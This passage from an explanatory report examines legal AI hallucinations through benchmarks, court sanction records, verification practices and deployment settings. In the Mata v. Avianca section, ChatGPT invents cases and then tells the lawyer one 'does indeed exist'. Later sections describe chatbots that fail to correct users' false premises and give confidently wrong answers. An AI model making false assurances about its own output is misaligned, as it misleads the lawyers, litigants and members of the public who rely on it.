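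vLex advertised the result in vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), saying that Vincent AI produced fewer hallucinations than humans. The difference between three and four is too small to support that. Even the difference between three and 11 is only suggestive. If the two tools were equally likely to cause each hallucination, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

The trial also can't show how much retrieval contributed, because Vincent AI and o1-preview are different systems, and Vincent AI supplies ready-made prompts as well as documents. A better test would give students the same model with and without search. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access to the tools but did not fund the study.

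### Whether users catch the errors

Dahn argues that misgrounded citations pose little risk when the answer is otherwise correct, because a lawyer who reads the cited case will notice the problem. Magesh and the other Stanford researchers consider these citations potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because they are harder to spot. Both views depend on how carefully people check citations, which neither the Stanford audit nor the Vals AI comparison measured.

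The student trial comes closer, because it counted only hallucinations that remained in the work students handed in. Its time savings also account for any time the students spent checking. But the published counts don't show how many errors the students found and removed, so a low count could reflect a reliable tool or careful students. Practising lawyers with a filing deadline may also check less carefully than students who have just been trained for an experiment.

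Experience with false citations may make people more careful. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students about how thoroughly they verify AI answers. Students who had seen fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5 for checking, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The reverse is also possible, since people who check more citations will find more false ones.

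Relying on AI can also make good work worse. Midwest Frontier AI describes another randomised trial, with about 100 law students, that Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues released in April 2026. Stronger writers sometimes did worse after using AI to revise their work, according to the American Arbitration Association's interview with Schwarcz, *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the AI may explain the decline.

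## Court records of invented and misdescribed authorities

In the student trial, graders found the false citations that remained after the students finished checking. Judges sometimes find the same kind of error in court filings, and their decisions can show how the error got there and what consequences it had.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart struck his knee on a flight. In January 2023 Avianca argued that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was "like a super search engine". ChatGPT couldn't search the web or a case database at the time, so its answers came only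 from what it had learned in training.

Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) recounts how Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline. ChatGPT produced the argument without citing a case. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT invented them. Each request assumed that such cases existed, much like the false-premise questions in Dahl and colleagues' test. One invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number and a law report citation that belonged to other cases. Its text began with a wrongful death claim and turned into a complaint about an overbooked flight.

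A colleague signed the brief and filed it on 1 March without reading any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of them, and that the few they found didn't support the claims. The court ordered copies of the cases. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but in late April his firm sent the court excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. That answer came from the same weights as the invented case, so it was not an independent check. It may not have caused the false filing. Schwartz's first affidavit suggested that he had asked before giving the cases to the court, but his later declaration dated the exchange to May, after Judge Castel had threatened sanctions and when Schwartz already suspected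 that the case was fake. Castel treated the changing accounts as evidence of bad faith.

The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The case is famous for its invented decisions. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten of them, along with one false quotation and seven real cases that the lawyers' submissions misrepresented.

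### Who files them, and with which tools

Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, includes a decision in his list if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He leaves out false citations with no apparent link to AI.

Charlotin's database had 206 cases on 10 July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill AI, a company that sells US legal data, counted 2,184 by 10 October 2026. The database grew by about four entries a day between the first two dates and five a day between the last two, though some entries may be older decisions that Charlotin learned of late. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

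Invented citations were the most common error up to December 2025, according to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), followed by misrepresented precedents, false quotations and other misrepresented authorities. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives later figures from a public tracker, probably Charlotin's, because the totals are close. Of the tracker's 2,203 matters, 933 (42%) involve a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. One filing can contain both kinds of error, as the one in *Mata* did.

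Of the 1,492 American entries in October, 885 involve only people without a lawyer and 587 involve lawyers. The table lists the tools the database records for the lawyers.

| Tool recorded, US entries involving lawyers | Entries |
|---|---|
| "Implied" | 321 |
| "Unidentified" | 145 |
| A named tool | 117 |
| – ChatGPT or a GPT model | about 57 |
| – A product sold to lawyers | roughly 30–40 |
| – Claude | 14 |
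| – Copilot | 6 |
| – Gemini | 5 |
| – Perplexity | 3 |

Only a fifth of the entries name a tool, and some name more than one. Lawyers may also be more willing to admit using a respected research product than a free chatbot, so the table is a poor guide to which tools cause the most errors. It also doesn't distinguish failures of memory from failures of search, because the database has no field for whether the tool looked anything up. ChatGPT was already searching the web by default in Vals AI's test in July 2025, so a 2026 entry that names ChatGPT could describe either kind of failure.

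Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a smaller British list. It had 76 entries on 3 September 2026, when he published *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), and 100 on 28 October, when he published *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). Of the 100, 24 are from the Employment Tribunal, 21 from the First-tier Tribunal, 17 from the High Court and 16 from the Upper Tribunal. Lee provisionally attributes 64 to people or companies without a lawyer (or lawyers representing themselves) and 18 to lawyers or law firms. The other 18 are mixed or unclear. He includes suspected and disputed cases, so an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

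He also cautions that the split doesn't show which group makes more mistakes. Litigants without lawyers could dominate both lists because they file more AI-written documents, because more of those documents contain errors, or because courts look at them more closely. There is some reason to expect more errors in their documents, since court decisions cited by Liu and colleagues observe that these litigants have no access to commercial databases and often don't know that AI can invent a case.

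### When the lawyer had a search tool

Retrieval was available in some of the recorded cases. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The federal appeals court warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites the case and Magesh and colleagues' audit as evidence that retrieval tools hallucinate. In October another federal court reviewed filings whose author, according to Demir, admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

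These admissions show that someone used a product with access to real cases and still filed errors, but not which step failed. The search may have returned the wrong cases, the model may have misreported the right ones, or the lawyer may have introduced a mistake while editing. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a lawyer named Casetext and vLex among her sources, and the court made no finding about which had produced the errors. Auditors can look for the failed step because they keep the question, the retrieved documents and the answer.

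An English case from October 2026 leaves even more questions unanswered. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, had decided to continue prosecuting a child. A senior prosecutor's written record of the decision cited a 2024 case, *R v J*, three times, but everyone now agrees it doesn't exist. She explained in a witness statement that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The child's lawyers replied that the propositions she had drawn from *R v J* weren't in *R v JTB* either.

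Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the judges called the explanation unsatisfactory but didn't say how the citation had got into the record. They then considered whether the propositions themselves were wrong. The child's lawyers accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected their criticisms of the others. On a legal benchmark, the prosecutor's statements of law would count as largely correct but ungrounded. They would have passed a test that marks only correctness but failed one that checks citations.

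### How false authorities got past the checks

In an earlier CPS case, several people missed invented citations. In June 2025 the service cited two nonexistent authorities in a document opposing two appeals against extradition. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that a junior barrister repeated the citations in a second document, and that nobody noticed them when the court considered whether to allow the appeals to go ahead. The barrister later raised doubts internally, shortly before the other side did too. By February 2026 the prosecution had dropped the two authorities from its main written argument, but didn't explain there that they were false. The CPS blamed inadequate checking by a reviewing lawyer, according to the AI Incident Database, and the High Court found that the errors had not affected the appeals.

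Checking only some of the citations can leave invented ones undetected. In an Australian case that CBS News covered, defence lawyers confirmed that the first citations in a submission were accurate and assumed that the rest were too. The prosecutor didn't check them. The judge's staff discovered the problem when they couldn't find the cases.

Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and two of them, in random positions, are invented. The chance that a lawyer who checks only the first five will miss both is

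(15/20) × (14/19) ≈ 55%

Checking ten still misses both 24% of the time.

Looking up every citation would catch nearly all invented cases. CourtListener's free lookup tool compares a citation with more than 18 million others. Hicks, writing for the non-profit that runs the tool, points out that it can't show whether a case supports the claim it is cited for. Citators, which show whether a later court has overturned the case, usually require a paid subscription.

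A court filing can still contain false or unsupported statements of law after a lawyer removes the invented quotations or cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026 in which a lawyer took the quotation marks off invented quotations but kept the false statements of law. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers in Oregon deleted fake cases but kept the propositions those cases had supposedly supported, which the court called a cover-up.

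A false description also gives little indication of where it came from. In a 2026 insolvency case, an English court couldn't find the wording that a law firm had attributed to the Insolvency Rules. SCC Online reports that the court was initially concerned that AI had invented the wording during the firm's research. But lawyers also misread rules without AI, and the filing would look the same.

Software can help find such errors, but it also makes errors. Demir tested this with passages from American court opinions in which a court cites a case and briefly describes its holding. He removed the description and asked models to choose the right one from a list, or to answer that none fitted. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, he replaced the right holding in the list with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the correct answer. On these passages, GPT-4o-mini chose a wrong holding 85.6%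 of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 37.8%, and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, 30.1%. However, Jev also answered "none" for 26.2% of the passages that did have a correct option.

Gemini's wrong citations fell by half when its answer was accepted only if one of these probability models agreed, but more passages had to be sent to a person. The models saw the passage but not the cited case, and those that write text ran with little or no reasoning. A checker that reads the case should do better.

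### What the errors cost

By Vaquill AI's count, 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers include a payment of more than one dollar. The median payment is $3,000, and the largest, in *Couvrette*, is $110,204.38. These sums include both penalties and orders to pay the other side's legal fees. The database records a professional sanction in 116 entries. Clients can also lose their lawyer. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred the plaintiffs' lawyer from representing them after finding false citations and holdings in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The lawyer also had to pay up to $10,000 of the opposing lawyers' costs.

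The size of a penalty is a poor measure of how serious the AI error was, because judges also punish what lawyers do afterwards. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if Mata's lawyers had admitted the problem promptly. In *Fletcher*, the court fined the lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. Most of the harm may not appear in these figures, since opponents and judges spend hours looking for cases that don't exist.

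### Why the count is not an error rate

The number of cases that reach a database in a year depends on three things:

recorded cases = A × e × d

The number of cases in the database is the product A × e × d, where A is the number of filings prepared with AI, e is the share of them that contain a false authority, and d is the share of those faulty filings that a court notices and discusses in a decision that the database then records. Only this product is known. According to MPR News, Charlotin suspected in July 2025 that there were many more cases than he had found, but nobody knows how many.

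American entries involving lawyers rose almost fifteenfold, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October. The count would have risen about as much in 2025 with no change in the error rate e if AI use had tripled and courts had become five times as likely to catch and report an error. It would also have done so if use had risen tenfold, detection had tripled and e had halved. Detection has probably improved, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. Liu and colleagues' drafting experiment measures e more directly, but only for invented cases.

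The value of d is also probably lower for misdescribed cases than for invented ones, because misdescribed cases are harder to spot. In many of the 933 matters with a misdescribed authority, the court may have noticed the error only because an invented case in the same filing led it to check the rest. If so, the database misses most filings in which every case is real and one is misdescribed. Misdescribed cases are also the errors that a search tool with working links is most likely to leave. To estimate how common such filings are, researchers would have to draw a random sample of filings and read every authority cited in them.

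## Which failure matters in which setting

The harm from an error depends on who reads the answer and whether they can check it, as well as on whether the tool works from memory or from documents. Judges and opposing lawyers read what litigants file, but nobody reviews what a chatbot tells a tenant who never goes to court.

### A member of the public with a general chatbot

Someone who asks a general chatbot about an eviction may get an answer from memory or from a web search, often without knowing which. Even with web search switched on, a chatbot may not use it for every question.

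When a model does search, it may find the wrong page. Broome (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, quotes an example from two officials at the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Google's AI overview put the cost of setting up a charity at £40 by post or £13 online, while the fee to incorporate a company had been £124 or £100 since February 2026. According to a passage quoted on the blog spitevillage (2026), in *Why AI is picking up incorrect government information*, the official page on registering a company was up to date, but the AI tool used an unmaintained government page because that page mentioned charities.

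Even a perfect search can't supply facts that the user leaves out. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that legal benchmarks use questions prepared by experts, with the relevant facts in order and the irrelevant ones removed. In about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases that US state courts receive each year, at least one side has no lawyer to do that work. People without lawyers often bury the important facts in a long story or omit them, and they may not know the legal terms. Lou and Shin cite a study of general tasks in which models filled in missing details without saying so 41.1% of the time. If the tenant in the earlier example forgot to mention Arden, a model might pick a state.

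In a small experiment, Lou and Shin also tested three older, small OpenAI models on 100 multiple-choice law exam questions, adding typing errors to some questions and sentences about beautiful scenery to others. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. Lou and Shin don't treat this as firm evidence, and they didn't test the effect of omitted facts, which are probably the more serious problem.

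Not every legal benchmark uses lawyer-prepared questions, though they state that all the ones they know of do. Half of the Canadian questions described earlier imitate people without legal training. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a Chinese consultation task in which users are vague or emotional and leave out a fact that decides the case. A model earns credit by asking for that fact. None of the ten models tested did well on the benchmark as a whole, which also covers case analysis and drafting.

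Chatbots have become more likely to give specific legal advice. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, turned 65 court cases about unlicensed legal help into three-turn conversations and used them to test 23 models released since 2023. An AI classifier labelled 58.4% of the responses as advice that courts reserve for lawyers, and newer models gave more of it. 81.0% of responses suggested contacting a lawyer or legal aid organisation, but for the typical model, that rate fell by 12.6 percentage points after the first turn.

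The 58.4% includes correct advice, so it isn't an error rate. Four attorneys each read ten conversations to judge the quality of the advice. They found it incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous, and stressed that the chatbots had failed to ask for essential facts. In immigration cases, some suggestions could have made a migrant more visible to officials seeking to deport them.

Chatbots can also miss a user's mistake. The consumer organisation Which? asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the limit for these tax-free UK accounts was £20,000. Neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the figure.

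### Whether lay people notice

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, showed UK adults answers to legal questions, some from a lawyer and some from a language model. In two experiments, people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyer's. In a third, a new group told the two sources apart better than chance, so mistaking the model's answers for a lawyer's may not explain the preference. None of the experiments tested whether people could tell right advice from wrong.

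Feeling familiar with a topic may not help either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of general search questions, people who trusted the chatbot more or felt more familiar with the subject did worse when its answer was wrong. The same could happen to tenants who know the everyday details of a dispute with their landlord.

Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 Reddit threads in which people described using AI for a real legal problem. Only 17.3% reported checking the advice independently, though others may have done so without saying so. In 19.6% of the threads, the user asked other Reddit users to assess the advice early enough to act on their replies. Fifteen people compared several models, but this offers little protection if the models make the same errors, as they often did in the Colombian benchmark.

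A UK survey suggests that people commonly act on AI advice without checking it outside law too. Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) reports that 43% of UK adults had asked a chatbot for personal advice, most often about health, money or their career. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports from the same survey that 18% of adults had acted on such advice without a second opinion. Uswitch sells comparison and switching services, and the figures don't isolate legal questions.

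If nobody catches the error, the user may miss a deadline or lose a home, with little chance of compensation. Escher and colleagues explain that someone who isn't a lawyer generally can't be liable for legal malpractice, because there is no lawyer-client relationship. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of filings. OpenAI argues that the law can't cover ChatGPT because it is a tool and not a "person".

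### A lawyer with a research product

Open-book tests most closely resemble how a lawyer uses a product such as Lexis+ AI. Since these products link to real cases, the most likely serious error is a real authority that doesn't support the claim. But many lawyers also use general chatbots. Hicks cites a 2026 industry report in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI at work. In a Law360 Pulse survey that summer, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. Neither result shows how often the tools searched or how carefully anyone checked the answers.

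Lawyers have a professional duty to check AI output. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, advises that relying on such output without appropriate independent verification could breach the duty of competence. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. In *Ayinde v. Haringey*, decided in June 2025, the English High Court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The court applied the same duty to lawyers who rely on research that somebody else did with AI. A lawyer who reads only a product's summary of a case hasn't met this duty, even if the summary includes a working link to the case.

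An argument can be weak even when every citation in it is sound, so citation lookups, citators and a careful reading of each case may not reveal the problem. Hicks cites research by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice such mistakes.

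A general distrust of AI doesn't replace these checks. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers gave lower ratings to documents labelled as AI-generated, but they criticised the language more than the correctness. If a lawyer misses an error, the opponent or the judge may still find it, and the lawyer may face the sanctions described earlier. If nobody finds it, the court may decide the case on a false statement of law.

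### A legal team with a fixed set of files

When a team asks a model about the contracts in a company sale, the necessary facts are already in the files. This resembles a gold-context test, except that the relevant documents are mixed with irrelevant ones. Harvey built its Legal Agent Benchmark around such work. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. One gives the agent a folder of documents about the $458 million sale of a fictional software company. The agent must find which contracts let the other side object or change the terms when the company's owner changes, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. Its work must meet 57 criteria covering nine issues.

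Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives all-pass scores for 44 models on 120 unpublished tasks, with internet access switched off.

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% |

The public tasks have about 60 criteria each. If the unpublished ones are similar, Gemini 4 Argon missed about two criteria per task on average. The misses must have clustered, as in Legal Research Bench, because independent misses would have left only about 10% of the tasks with no misses. With 120 tasks, the standard error for a score near 27% is about four points, so the top two models are indistinguishable. Thomson Reuters' much higher score for its own model is probably the share of criteria it met.

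Grupen and colleagues justify all-pass grading by arguing that a report with eight of ten risks is materially incomplete. A missing risk could change the price or surface after the sale. But the criteria also cover formatting, which a reviewing lawyer can fix quickly, so a failed task doesn't always mean a dangerous omission. All-pass grading also means that one faulty criterion can make a whole task impossible to pass. Harvey had to remove 17 criteria that no model could meet, which could have affected up to 14% of the tasks.

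An omission from a memo is harder to catch than a false statement, because the reviewer has nothing to look up. A partner may have to reread the contracts to find it, which takes away much of the time saved by using the model.

A closed-book test measures little of this skill. Claude Fable 5.2, which almost never invented a statute section in the Thai test, completed 5.0% of Harvey's tasks. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model with a much weaker memory for Thai law than Anthropic's best, completed 14.2%. Memory still matters because, with the internet off, a model must remember any rule that the files don't state, such as whether a merger counts as transferring a contract under the governing law.

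### A small model on an office's own computers

A court, firm or ministry may run a small open-weight model offline so that confidential files never leave the building. Without a local collection of law, the model answers closed-book, and false memories are the most likely error. Adding a search tool may not help, since several small models in the Thai test never used theirs. A pipeline that always searches avoids that problem, but staff still have to keep the local collection up to date.

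The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, checked AI models' answers to more than 22,000 machine-written questions about public services against official guidance. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Qwen3-32B said a maternity grant was available in Scotland when it isn't. If the models had no search tool, these are closed-book errors, and retrieving the right page would probably have prevented both. The institute also found that smaller models often did about as well as larger ones at lower cost, so small size alone isn't a reason to reject a model.

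Staff are the main safeguard, but on an offline computer they can't check an answer by following a link. They need another way to read the current law. Otherwise, a wrong rule could enter advice or an official decision and recur in every similar file.

### A public body's assistant

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, is an open-book system with a curated collection. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), it uses only guidance published on GOV.UK. It filters pages to favour current, authoritative ones, splits them by heading and ranks the passages by meaning, date and document type. A model classifies each question as a request for information, advice or something else. Separate checks then screen the question and the answer.

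The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. Assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards for published content, and many inaccurate answers covered part of the question. The assistant answered 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% applies only to questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions received an accurate answer. The government tested its own product and measured accuracy against its own guidance, which can be less detailed than the law.

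Outside tests showed the same weakness. LITRG, a British group that helps people on low incomes with tax, tried common questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the assistant correctly explained whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return, but wrongly said that giving a house to a sister would create no capital gains tax. When someone with a £33,000 pension asked about repaying a winter heating payment, its answer began with "No". Repayment depends on whether total income exceeds £35,000, so £2,001 of other income would change the answer. The assistant mentioned the limit further down, where a hurried reader could miss it.

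Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes another answer that left out a condition such as an income threshold and didn't ask for the information needed to apply it. Such an answer can match a government page and still mislead the person who asked.

The user can catch an omission by opening the linked page, and the government also reviews conversation logs. But Which? explains that taxpayers remain responsible for tax and penalties after a wrong answer. The tax authority may have to honour its own mistaken advice in rare cases of serious unfairness, but the assistant's repeated warnings to check the guidance make that unlikely. In the United States, Cohn (2026), in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*, reported that the tax agency's chatbots could also lead people to file incorrect returns.

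### A country whose law is hard to find online

Where little law is online, memory and retrieval are both weak. Training text contains few copies of each rule, and a search can't return a statute that nobody has digitised. A model would do poorly on a closed-book test and might do little better on an open-book one. Its most likely error is to confidently state an outdated rule or one from a better-documented country.

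Evidence from India shows how the first of these can happen. John and colleagues tested three chatbots on 60 contract-law cases, including questions about an amendment that made courts more likely to order someone to carry out a contract. The rate of wrong answers given with high confidence was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity, which is built around web search, and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI's rating of its own confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10. India publishes a lot of law online, so these results don't show how large the problem is where amendments exist only on paper.

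Local lawyers with access to official gazettes could catch such errors, but automatic checks would be less reliable. Even in the United States, one AI checker flagged many genuine cases as false because of gaps in a free database. Where the gaps are larger, users may learn to ignore the warnings. People could then copy a wrong rule from one document to another because few can look up the original.

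### The six settings compared

The likeliest errors in this table are judgements from the evidence above, since no study has measured all six settings in the same way.

| Setting | Closest test condition | Likeliest serious error | Who could catch it | Cost if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public, general chatbot | Closed-book or open-book, depending on whether it searches | Advice based on a missing or false fact | The user, who often can't; later an official or judge | A lost home, money or immigration status |
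| Lawyer, research product | Open-book | A real authority that doesn't support the claim | The lawyer, then the opponent and the judge | A lost argument or a wrong ruling |
| Legal team, fixed files | Gold-context with irrelevant files added; closed-book for outside law | An overlooked clause or risk | A reviewer who rereads the files | A bad deal or an unexpected liability |
| Office with a small offline model | Closed-book, unless it searches a local collection | A false rule from memory | Staff with separate access to current law | The same mistake in many files |
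| Public body's assistant | Open-book with curated pages | A missing exception or condition | A user who opens the linked page; staff who review logs | Unpaid tax, penalties or a lost benefit |
| Country with little law online | Closed-book, or open-book with large gaps | An outdated or foreign rule | A local lawyer with official sources | A false rule that spreads unchecked |

### When memory matters in a tool that searches

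A model uses its memory before it reads any document, because it has to choose what to search for. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that turn vague questions into legal queries. If a tenant writes that the landlord has cut off the heating, a model that knows the term "constructive eviction" can search for cases that never mention heating. Memory helped the search in a similar way in the German exam test.

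Memory can also help a model notice that a search has missed something. Suppose a search returns the rule on deposits but not a separate section that exempts student housing. A model that remembers such exemptions has more reason to search again than one that knows only the retrieved text. But knowing more law doesn't always make a model more cautious, as the extra legal training in the Korean fire-safety experiment showed.

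Finally, a tool may answer from memory because the search failed or never ran. If it uses documents for a share q of the questions, its overall accuracy is

q × open-book accuracy + (1 − q) × closed-book accuracy

A chatbot that answers 80% of questions correctly from documents and 50% from memory would get 77% right if it searched for nine questions in ten, and 65% right if it searched for half of them, assuming the searched questions were picked at random. It would do better if it skipped the search only when its answer from memory was correct, but Meta AI's high confidence in the Indian test suggests that a model's own confidence rating is a poor way to decide when to search.
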